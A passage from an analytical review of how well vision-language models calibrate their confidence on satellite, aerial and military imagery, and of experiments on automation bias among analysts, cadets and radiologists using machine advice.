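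*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* argues that calibration is the wrong standard for such statements. It treats a model's "95 percent" as testimony, like a witness's account, and says readers should ask whether the model's reasons support the figure and whether the figure changes when contrary evidence appears. The trained models did poorly on both points. But a model's confidence should also be tested for calibration. Stated probabilities can be scored whoever gives them, as the Canadian intelligence forecasts were, and a witness who is wrong half the time when "95 percent sure" is unreliable however good the reasons sound.

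### Ambiguous and unfamiliar images

All these tests assume that each question has one right answer and that the model has some chance of finding it. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, tested models on images that are inherently ambiguous or don't belong to any of the expected categories. Newer and larger models handled these images better than older ones. But models tended to follow the instruction to classify so strictly that they often confidently classified unclear or anomalous images.

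On everyday photographs, instructing the models to abstain when uncertain made them much more reliable, and nearly perfect in several settings. The same instruction did not produce reliable abstention when the models classified galaxies by shape, because they lacked the specialized knowledge. Without knowledge of the features that distinguish two kinds of galaxy, a model can't identify the images that don't show them. Distinguishing a T-72 tank from a T-90 may pose a similar problem.

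Wang and Nalisnick also offer a way to predict whether the instruction will work on a new type of image. They have the model caption an image several times and measure how much the captions differ. An agency could run such a check on unlabeled imagery, but it would still need labeled images to measure how often the model's accepted answers were right.

### Repeated tries with the strongest models

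Most of the models in these studies are now old or small. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. It measured consistency, not calibration, but its results are relevant to any method that uses agreement as a sign of confidence.

The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times, then estimated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

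| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right | All 16 right, vision questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |

On a single try, these models did better than individual people, who got 90.8 percent of the original questions right. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had failed and at least three of four people had solved. Refusals also account for some of the Claude models' failures.

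Perception errors made up 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers, led by misjudged positions or directions (31 percent) and miscounted objects (23 percent). Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its 16-answer score on vision questions only from 67 to 70 percent, while its score on math and algorithmic questions rose from 55 to 98 percent.

Agreement between repeated tries gives no warning of errors on questions that a model gets wrong every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2 percent of single tries and on all four tries for 2.1 percent of questions, so nearly all of its errors were of this kind. This result rests on only about a dozen questions, but for the other 17 models, between half and three-quarters of failures were also of this kind.

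Agreement between two models also gives an analyst less support than agreement between two independent readers, because models from different companies evidently have trouble with some of the same pictures. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three.

Kelly and colleagues also had a model label whether wrong answers expressed doubt or offered alternatives. Anthropic's models hedged in one of these ways in 39 percent of their failed cases, Google's in 14 percent and OpenAI's in 7 percent. A second labeling model found lower rates but the same order. Hedging is useful only if it is more common when the answer is wrong, but the researchers did not have the right answers labeled, so Anthropic's models may hedge more often in general.

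### Scale and training

Defenders of these models can reply that calibration is improving as models get larger and training gets better. The broadest evidence on size comes from Azad and colleagues, who applied conformal prediction to 18 models on six sets of 794 to 3,090 multiple-choice questions. They aimed for answer sets that contain the correct answer 90 percent of the time. Larger models needed smaller sets. InternVL3's average set shrank from 4.6 options with 1 billion parameters to 3.7 with 8 billion, and Gemma 3's from 4.6 with 4 billion to 4.1 with 27 billion. Azad and colleagues conclude that models with more knowledge also estimate their own uncertainty better.

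Smaller prediction sets don't establish that a model is better calibrated, because a more accurate model needs fewer options to reach 90 percent coverage even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. InternVL3's accuracy rose from 40 to 57 percent over the same range of model sizes. The sets remained large on hard questions. On MMMU-Pro, which offers up to ten options, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL needed sets of eight on average, which would hardly narrow an analyst's choices.

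Azad and colleagues' results are weaker still for models whose companies withhold token probabilities. They asked these models to write down a likelihood for each option and used that instead. On GPT-4o mini, whose real probabilities they could see, the written likelihoods had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the real ones. For two of the three models tested this way, the published set sizes are also identical on all six sets of questions, which is hard to believe of real measurements.

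A larger model's stated confidence can be better calibrated on some benchmarks and worse on others. In Xuan and colleagues' test, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had a lower calibration error than the 7-billion-parameter version on MMMU-Pro and MathVision. On MathVista, the larger model was more accurate but worse calibrated, with an error of 0.466 compared with 0.418 for the smaller one. GPT-4.1, a leading commercial model at the time, was still badly overconfident.

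The case for training is stronger. o3, a commercial model, stated much more reasonable confidence than its contemporaries, and VL-Calibration improved every model that Xiao and colleagues tried, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters. The gains were smaller on some material. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model still had an ECE of 0.220 on MMMU-Pro, about three times its average. A buyer can reasonably expect training to help, but cannot assume that the improvement will carry over to a new kind of image.

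Several of the other findings come only from small open models. Ferdous's comparison used models with 2 billion parameters, Ta and colleagues' used 4 to 8 billion, and the planted-error experiments used 4 and 8 billion. Larger models might connect their confidence more closely to what they write, or have internal probabilities that reveal errors better. Outsiders can't easily check this, because these experiments need access to token probabilities or to the model's inner workings.

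Rising accuracy can also be mistaken for better calibration. The strongest models now get about 97 percent of easy questions right, and at that accuracy even GPT-4.1, which habitually reports near-certainty, would have looked well calibrated. To test whether a newer model's calibration has improved, evaluators have to include images hard enough that it often fails and check whether its confidence falls with its accuracy.

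## Tests on satellite, aerial and military imagery

Vision-language models learn mostly from ordinary photographs, where objects appear large and are seen from the side. In a satellite image, a vehicle may be a small rectangle among hundreds of similar shapes. Several large tests measure how accurately models read such images, but few studies check whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy.

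### Accuracy on overhead images

*OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 9,275 images from public datasets, Google Earth, the European Sentinel satellites and China's Jilin-1 satellites. The images cover more than 400 cities at resolutions from 5 centimeters to 30 meters per pixel. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 vision-language models on 10,738 images, all of military scenes. These images show airports, ports, barracks, training grounds, radar sites and launch sites in 24 countries, and come from Google Earth and companies such as Maxar, Airbus and Planet Labs. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

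| Task | Best score, OmniEarth | Best score, RRS-10K |
|---|---|---|
| Name the land cover or type of site | 89.3% (GPT-4o) | 87.9% (Gemini-3-Flash) |
| Count objects | 60.5% (InternVL3.5-8B) | 63.5% (Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking) |
| Name the exact type of object, such as an aircraft model | 63.4% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | no such task |
| Identify a change between dates | scored as free text | 94.4% (GPT-5.4) |
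| Assess disaster damage | 40.6% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | no such task |
| Judge the season or similar cues | 41.1% (Qwen3-VL-32B) | 62.6% (Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct) |
| Reject objects that aren't there | 75.8% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | 99.4% (Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking) |

The best models name a whole scene well, but they are much worse at counting and at telling similar objects apart, which the garrison example mostly requires. An analyst's task is also harder than these tests, because most of the questions are multiple choice. OmniEarth questions usually offer two to six options, so guessing is right 17 to 50 percent of the time. On measurement questions, the wrong options differ from the right one by more than 30 percent, yet the best model chose correctly 37 percent of the time.

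A model's score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its score on another. GPT-4o answered 34 percent of the counting questions correctly in OmniEarth and 61 percent in RRS-10K. When asked to draw a box around an object, Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 65 percent of the time in OmniEarth and never in RRS-10K. A model is unlikely to lose that ability completely between two sets of satellite images, so the zero probably reflects a mismatch between the coordinate formats used by the model and the scoring software.

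The high score for change between dates also needs careful interpretation. *EO-Jev* (Abouelhadid, Abuhani and colleagues, 2026) tested a model called d3-flash on pairs of images and found that it could detect whether something had changed but not identify what. It answered "buildings" to 401 of 468 questions about which kind of land cover had changed most, whatever the images showed. That answer would often be right in a fast-growing city, so a test there could easily miss the problem.

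Some models hardly use the image. Fu and colleagues repeated their questions without the pictures, and most models trained specifically on overhead imagery scored nearly as well as before. They suggest that repeated training on similar question formats teaches a model to answer from the wording and the options. General-purpose models' scores fell more without the pictures, as they should if the models use the image.

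### Objects that aren't there

Researchers say a model hallucinates when it reports something the image doesn't support. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) points out that a wrong answer isn't necessarily a hallucination. A model that miscounts fourteen tanks as thirteen has made an ordinary error, but it has hallucinated if it describes a tank on an empty road. Small objects, unclear boundaries and crowded layouts make hallucinations more likely in overhead images, according to *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026).

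*RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds mistakes about the image as a whole, a kind of hallucination that matters less in ordinary photographs. In one of its examples, a model took a black-and-white satellite image for a color one, then reported ten buildings where there was only farmland. In another, it described a railway station as a large industrial complex. Misjudging what sort of place the image shows can make every later sentence in a report wrong. Asking the model first what sensor took the picture is an easy check, because the analyst usually knows the answer.

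Questions that assume an object is present are especially risky. Army interpreters in the 1960s reported tanks that weren't there when told to verify their presence, and models have a similar weakness. In one test, Abouelhadid and colleagues asked models about things missing from the image, such as the color of an absent object, which the models should have declined to answer. d3-flash declined only 30 percent of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B, the model it was built from, 34 percent. Extra training on overhead images, including questions from other datasets about absent objects, raised the figure to 74 percent.

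Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking's 99 percent on rejecting absent objects, shown in the table above, is therefore surprisingly high. In a separate test by Lai and colleagues of whether a given object is present, the model scored only 52 percent. A tendency to answer "no" would produce this pattern, but it can't be confirmed from the published scores, which don't separate misses from false reports. GPT-5.4 scored 89 percent on rejecting absent objects and 86 percent on presence, which makes it the better choice for someone concerned about both kinds of error. A buyer who wants a model for searches would need the two error rates separately, since a model that always answers "no" would miss every launcher despite making no false reports.

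### Telling military vehicles apart

Published tests on military vehicles are much smaller. *Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (Barkley, George and Barati Farimani, 2026) tested four small models, with between 4 and 12 billion parameters, on frames from 55 ten-second video game clips recorded from the viewpoint of a low-flying drone.

| Model | Not a tank (15 trucks and similar vehicles) | Intact or destroyed (40 judgments) | Tank or infantry fighting vehicle (20 vehicles) |
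|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 100% | 97.5% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Gemma3-4B | 80% | 47.5% | 55% |
| Gemma3-12B | 93.3% | 70% | 70% |

An infantry fighting vehicle carries troops but has a turret, so it can look like a light tank. Gemma3-4B scored close to chance at telling the two apart, a far coarser distinction than that between a T-72 and a T-90.

Average accuracy hides the most serious error, which is mistaking intact vehicles for destroyed ones. Gemma3-12B recognized every destroyed vehicle but also called 12 of 20 intact ones destroyed. Anyone relying on it would conclude that much of a working unit was out of action. Its "destroyed" labels were correct in 20 of 32 cases (63 percent), and its "intact" labels were correct in all eight. Confidence scores for the model's answers would therefore need to differ between the two labels.

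The samples are too small to give precise accuracy rates. The best result on vehicle type, 18 right out of 20, is consistent with a true rate of about 68 to 99 percent. The conditions were also favorable, because Barkley and colleagues chose the frame from each clip in which an object detector had the highest confidence. They didn't measure the models' confidence in their identifications, so the test can't be used to assess calibration. The footage came from a game, so each vehicle's true identity is certain, but the results don't establish how the models would do on real drone video.

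### Calibration on overhead images

Researchers have rarely measured calibration on overhead imagery. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reviewed 152 papers on models for satellite and aerial images and found that none reported a calibration measure. Where the word "calibration" appeared, it referred to adjusting sensors.

In an earlier study of simpler models, Skurikhin and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2023) compared ten image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. They used 6,300 test images in 45 categories, such as harbors, bridges and power stations, plus ten copies of the set with altered brightness, contrast and rotation. Classifiers first trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs were more accurate and better calibrated than those trained only on overhead images. One classifier, ResNet50,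 nearly matched the best on the original images but fell behind on the altered ones, so a buyer who saw only the first result would have overrated it. These classifiers can't generate text, and the study is now mostly of historical interest.

The closest evidence on current models comes from Abouelhadid and colleagues, who measured calibration in 30 settings from 23 public benchmarks, excluding radar. Their model d3-flash is a vision-language model that developers converted into a "decision model," which returns a probability for each listed answer instead of writing text. The researchers then trained it further on overhead images to make EO-Jev.

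The further training significantly lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in 17 settings and raised it in five. ECE fell from 0.168 to 0.050 for grading building damage and from 0.254 to 0.062 for the questions about absent objects. When the test images were new but came from the same datasets as the training images, ECE for naming scenes and answering simple questions was typically between 0.01 and 0.03. This is much better calibration than *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports for one model on general images, which had an average internal confidence of 99.9 percent and an accuracy of 55.6 percent.

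Calibration got worse mostly on unfamiliar datasets or where many answers resembled one another. Wherever calibration worsened significantly, the model was overconfident, by 12 to 14 percentage points in the three worst settings. Training had made its probabilities more extreme everywhere, but its accuracy rose less on unfamiliar images. Similarly, a model trained on an agency's own archive could look well calibrated on held-back archive images but be overconfident on images from a new site.

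Calibration depends on the task as well as the model. RSThinker, a model specialized in overhead images, had an ECE between 0.004 and 0.052 on naming scenes, but 0.356 on one counting test and 0.712 on another. Its accuracy on that last test was 80 percent, so an ECE of 0.712 would mean that it gave most of its right answers very low probabilities. The scoring method is a more likely explanation. Abouelhadid and colleagues credited each specialized model with the better of two results, one from its written answer and one from its probabilities for the options, but could calculate ECE only from the probabilities. RSThinker may have counted well in its written answers while its option probabilities were almost meaningless. A calibration score therefore applies only to the way of answering that the evaluator tested.

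This study is of limited use to an analyst because it covers the model's internal confidence on questions with listed answers. A written report on a garrison has no such list, and any confidence figure in it would be one the model stated. The researchers propose sending answers below a confidence cutoff to a person, but they left testing this under changed conditions to future work.

### Why a model that worked last year may fail today

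A calibration result holds for images like those in the test. Overhead images can differ from them in many ways.

**Sensor and resolution.** Two satellites record the same field with different colors, noise and sharpness, and radar images hardly resemble photographs. Fu and colleagues asked models to match an optical image to a radar image of the same place. GPT-4o was right 73 percent of the time, and no other model exceeded 64 percent. Because the question stays the same when the resolution gets coarser, a model may keep naming object types that nobody could tell apart in the image.

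**Viewing angle and season.** Satellites rarely pass directly overhead, and a slanted view shows the side of a vehicle and hides whatever is behind it. Abouelhadid and colleagues found that about a fifth of d3-flash's correct answers in two kinds of test changed under some rotation of the image, even though an image taken from directly above has no right way up. Snow, leaves and long winter shadows also change how a scene looks.

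A model can't recognize a type of vehicle introduced after it was trained, and if it must choose from a list, every option may be wrong. Abouelhadid and colleagues cite a study in which models of this kind confidently misclassified categories they had never seen. An object detector with only "T-72" and "T-90" on its list can't report a third type.

**Camouflage and decoys.** An opponent may hide real equipment or display imitations and, unlike bad weather, may change methods after learning what the other side can detect. Models tend to report with high confidence that camouflaged equipment is absent or that a decoy is real, and confident errors do the most harm. The tasks in OmniEarth, RRS-10K and EO-Jev include neither camouflage nor decoys, so their scores don't measure how well a model resists deception.

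The object being sought can also be rarer in one search than in another, which changes the share of detections that are correct even if the images look the same.

Lehmann and colleagues tested how poor image quality affects confidence. They added a simple classifier to each of 16 image encoders, then applied artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to images from four datasets, at five levels of severity. Average accuracy was 84 percent on clean images. At the middle level of severity, it fell to 66 percent with blur, 34 percent with cloud and 15 percent with noise.

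Confidence fell much less than accuracy. Average ECE for the encoders trained on overhead imagery rose from 0.034 on clean images to 0.400 under the middle level of cloud, while for those trained on ordinary photographs it reached only 0.241. The researchers caution that the two groups also differed in design, size and training methods, so the kind of images they learned from may not explain the gap. Temperature scaling fitted to clean images left the overhead-trained group's ECE at 0.403. Another correction roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

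Abstention didn't help much either. On clean images, discarding the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy, but the gain shrank to zero as image damage increased, because many wrong answers had confidence as high as correct ones. At the highest level of damage, cloud covered the whole image and the only sensible answer was that the ground wasn't visible, but the classifiers couldn't give that answer.

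Lehmann and colleagues also ranked the encoders by calibration on clean images and again under cloud. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A buyer could therefore learn almost nothing from the clean-image ranking about which encoder was best calibrated under cloud.

These were synthetic changes, and full vision-language models might behave differently. But the researchers cite a separate benchmark of real changes in place, sensor and date, in which eight models for overhead imagery lost roughly 15 to 20 percent of their accuracy. A more promising approach is to check the image as well as the answer. *SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) combines a model's own uncertainty with two measures of how unusual the input is, one based on the physical features of the place and the other on the model's internal representation of the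 image. The system can then flag or withhold an answer even when the model's own uncertainty is low. This might catch images from a new sensor or of a strange landscape, but it would probably miss a good decoy in a familiar place, since decoys are meant to look normal.

### When the answer key is uncertain

Scoring calibration requires deciding which answers are correct, and for overhead images that judgment often comes from a person looking at the same picture. Lai and colleagues started from experts' descriptions of each kind of target and added text from *Jane's Defence Weekly*, Wikipedia and a fan-run military wiki. They then had GPT-5.4 draft the questions and answers, which people reviewed. They don't mention any inspection of the sites. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models they tested. It didn't rank first overall, but it led by a wide margin in drawing boxes around objects based on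 descriptions it had written itself.

Errors in the answer key distort calibration in a predictable way if they are unrelated to the model's own errors. Suppose the only labels are "tank" and "not a tank," the model is right with probability a, and the key is wrong with probability e. The model appears to be right when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

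Suppose a model is right 97 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 97 percent, but the answer key is wrong in one case in 20. The measured accuracy is 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05, or about 92 percent. In ICD 203 terms, a well-calibrated "almost certain" would look overconfident, as if it should have been "very likely." Even a model that was always right would score only 95 percent. The same key causes no distortion at a stated confidence of 50 percent, so label errors distort the measurement most at the top of the scale, where a commander is most likely to act.

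An evaluator who knows e can reverse the calculation, but the correction fails if people and models make the same mistakes. For example, a model might call all 100 vehicles in a test tanks at 98 percent confidence, when 90 are tanks and 10 are good decoys. If the analysts who write the answer key notice only two of the decoys, the key lists 98 tanks and the model appears perfectly calibrated, although it was right only 90 percent of the time. Adding more images labeled the same way would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong result.

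Sometimes an image is too unclear to settle what it shows. Suppose that for each of many hazy vehicles, six analysts in ten choose T-72 and four choose T-90, and the answer key records only the majority label. A model that gives T-72 a probability of 60 percent matches the split among the analysts exactly. But T-72 is always correct according to the key, so the model seems underconfident by 40 points and has a Brier score of 0.16, where zero is perfect. A model that gives T-72 a probability of 99 percent scores almost zero. If the evaluator instead scores each answer against the label of one randomly chosen analyst, the first model averages 0.24 and the second 0.39. Recording only the majority label therefore favors models that express more certainty than the analysts' split supports. Keeping every analyst's label avoids this, but the scores then measure agreement with analysts, who may all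 be wrong about the vehicle.

Benchmark builders usually remove hard cases. Fu and colleagues discarded ambiguous images and kept a sample only if both members of a checking pair agreed on it. This makes the answer key more reliable and the comparison between models fairer, but it also removes the images on which a model ought to be unsure. A good calibration score on the remaining images therefore wouldn't show how the model behaves on ambiguous ones, such as a hazy picture of a garrison.

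Better labels require evidence from outside the image, such as a site visit, a sharper picture from the same day or a controlled exercise in which the evaluators placed the vehicles themselves. Such evidence is expensive and hardest to get for an opponent's newest or best-hidden equipment. Evaluators can at least mark which labels are based on independent evidence and which on someone's reading of the original image, then calculate calibration separately for each group.

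## Experiments on how people use machine advice

A good model can still lead to bad reports if analysts accept its mistakes or ignore its correct answers. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It causes errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for example by reporting a decoy as a tank because the model labeled it a T-72. It also causes errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine gave no alert, for example by overlooking a missile launcher that the software didn't mark.

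Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. An experiment needs to measure both failures, because people who ignore every suggestion never show automation bias.

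### Identifying aircraft in seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

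In most rounds, Horowitz and Kahn then gave participants advice and told them it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They also told participants that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep their answer or change it.

Participants changed 23 percent of their answers. After advice from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer. The chance peaked at 25 percent for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident about what AI can do.

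The curve counts every change of answer, right or wrong, so it shows how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them. People with the most AI background may have ignored more good advice as well as more bad advice. There is better evidence that background helps among participants who had done badly during practice, whose accuracy rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

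The public also did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice, so these results probably overstate how readily a trained analyst would accept it.

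The rate of changed answers was about three percentage points higher in harder rounds. These rounds combined shorter time limits with better-hidden aircraft and always came last, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

### Cadets, officers and soldiers

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 percent of practice rounds right, and the public group got 52 percent.

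The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public group 18.2 percent. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background, so the cadets' greater skill doesn't explain the whole gap. Military training might explain it, but the cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar.

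Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which they treat as algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to accept because the advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so the cadets would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people ignore correct advice, though it is still good evidence about how they follow wrong advice.

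Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, whether it was a person or an AI. In the experiment, this description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, although it is usually sensible to trust a well-tested adviser more. Accrediting a model could similarly make analysts more willing to accept all its answers, including those about images unlike the ones it was tested on.

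"Black Box Warfare" found the opposite problem in an experiment that tested a replica of a real AI targeting aid on 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion, which helps only when the advice is right.

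An officer may agree that the software has found the right target and still refuse to approve a strike because civilians are nearby. An experimenter could easily mistake that refusal for distrust of the software. Imagery analysts who only identify objects have less reason to hold back, so the Israeli result may not apply to them.

Surveys of trust are less useful here because officers who say they distrust AI may still accept its answer when they have ten seconds to decide. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied what shapes trust in AI for strategic decisions among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. None of these studies tested working imagery analysts on real military images.

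### Deliberately wrong suggestions in radiology

Radiologists do the work most similar to military imagery analysis. They search images for small signs of something that is usually absent, then decide what those signs mean. The comparison is imperfect because an opposing army can change its appearance to fool the software.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggested rating was right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The table adds the group sizes from a 2023 Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

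| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, did much better than the others but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. These figures don't show how the same people would have done with no suggestion. The researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often advice is wrong in a hospital.

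Errors may be harder to catch when a system is seldom wrong. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warns in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that even experienced image readers who are used to a good system might not notice when a software update changes its performance. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its system on images typical of its own patients. An intelligence agency could do the same with images from the regions it watches.

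Experience gave better protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable without AI but only 23 percent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent for very experienced readers. Each figure is based on just 30 readings, so it would be risky to assume that senior analysts are immune to this bias.

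Wrong advice can also affect a reader's recommendation when the reader has described the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4 percent of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the recommended care to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right care in only 4.3 percent of evaluations.

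An analyst might similarly identify a row of T-72s correctly, then accept a model's mistaken claim that the tank battalion has returned from an exercise. A vision-language model can make both statements in one paragraph, and an experiment that scored only the identification would miss the error.

AI can also make readers more confident without giving them a better reason to be. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. An analyst who does this with a hazy image would be treating the model as a second source, although its output is based on the same image. That would raise analytic confidence, in the ICD 203 sense, without new evidence.

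### Missing what the machine did not flag

Most of these experiments measure errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure errors of omission because participants who got no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

Experience may protect less against omission errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to these errors than inexperienced ones. An expert can examine and reject a false alarm, but an expert who has learned to rely on alerts may not look when there isn't one.

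An agency could measure omission in imagery analysis by putting images of known launchers among those the software left unmarked and counting how many launchers its analysts find in a normal shift. Analysts who never open unmarked images will find none, however skilled they are.

### Displaying a model's uncertainty

Showing a confidence score can help people decide when to rely on a machine. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how people used AI advice before and after the researchers added different kinds of support. When participants could see the AI's confidence, they followed its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Detailed explanations of the AI's reasoning made little immediate difference, even though participants found them helpful.

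The military experiment in *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested where to display probabilities for targets that software had identified in a simulated battle. One design showed them in labels beside the targets on a tactical map, and the other showed them only when the user moved the cursor over a dot. The labels gave users a better understanding of the situation and ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities. The sample was small, and a better understanding doesn't guarantee the right decision. Still, a busy analyst is more likely to use a number that is already on the screen.

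The most relevant work on analysts is still at the planning stage. In July 2025 Dreslin and Baweja, in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, proposed a study for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on how analysts interpret uncertainty from foundation models (large general-purpose models, including vision-language models). They planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories and show them model outputs that expressed uncertainty in different ways. Interviews could reveal what analysts prefer and misunderstand, but not which format leads to fewer errors. Dreslin and Baweja suggest testing that with a controlled experiment.

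In a 2020 experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, an AI assistant flagged medical cases that experts would probably disagree on and gave arguments for the competing classifications. Experts then reviewed more of the disputed cases. This approach is close to what the standard on alternatives calls for, and it directs people's limited time to the cases that need it. The experts' accuracy in correcting the AI's labels depended partly on how relevant its arguments were, so a model that produces weak alternatives might not help.

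Other studies suggest that uncertainty information is hardest to use when analysts need it most. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) found that novices who were shown a model's uncertainty said they slowed down and thought more analytically, which an analyst watching live video may not have time to do. Salimzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on AI more, but less appropriately, in complex and uncertain tasks than in simpler ones.

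Changing the format alone may not solve the problem. Dreslin and Baweja also describe a 2025 study of intelligence analysis by Dhami, Witt and De Werd, which compared probability words with pictures of uncertainty. Analysts responded slightly more to differences in the words than to differences in the pictures, but they were inconsistent with every format. Two analysts who see the same "70 percent" could still treat the vehicle differently.

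### Hedged and fluent wording

A vision-language model's wording also affects how certain its answer seems. Dreslin and Baweja cite a 2017 study by Juanchich and colleagues, which found that people interpret "I am certain" and "It is uncertain" differently depending on the speaker's expertise. People can often judge a colleague's expertise from years of working together, but they may have to judge a model's from only a few previous answers and its fluent style.

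Models and people may also attach different probabilities to the same word. *When Probably Isn't Enough*, from USC's Information Sciences Institute, describes research by Mayank Kejriwal, who warns that different interpretations of "likely" or "probably" could cause miscommunication when the stakes are high. Printing the ICD 203 range beside the word would help only if the developer had checked that the model uses the word for probabilities in that range.

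Fluent writing may make automation bias worse, because a polished paragraph can sound more certain than the model's accuracy justifies. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration Through Visualization*, by Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues, describes an exploratory design project on ways to mark uncertainty in language-model summaries for intelligence analysis.

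Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by giving analysts the same identifications, some of them wrong, as a bare label, a single sentence or a long paragraph, and counting how many wrong ones the analysts accept in each form. If analysts accept more wrong identifications from the paragraph than from the label, the writing is adding to the risk, because the identification and the image are the same.

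### Warnings and training

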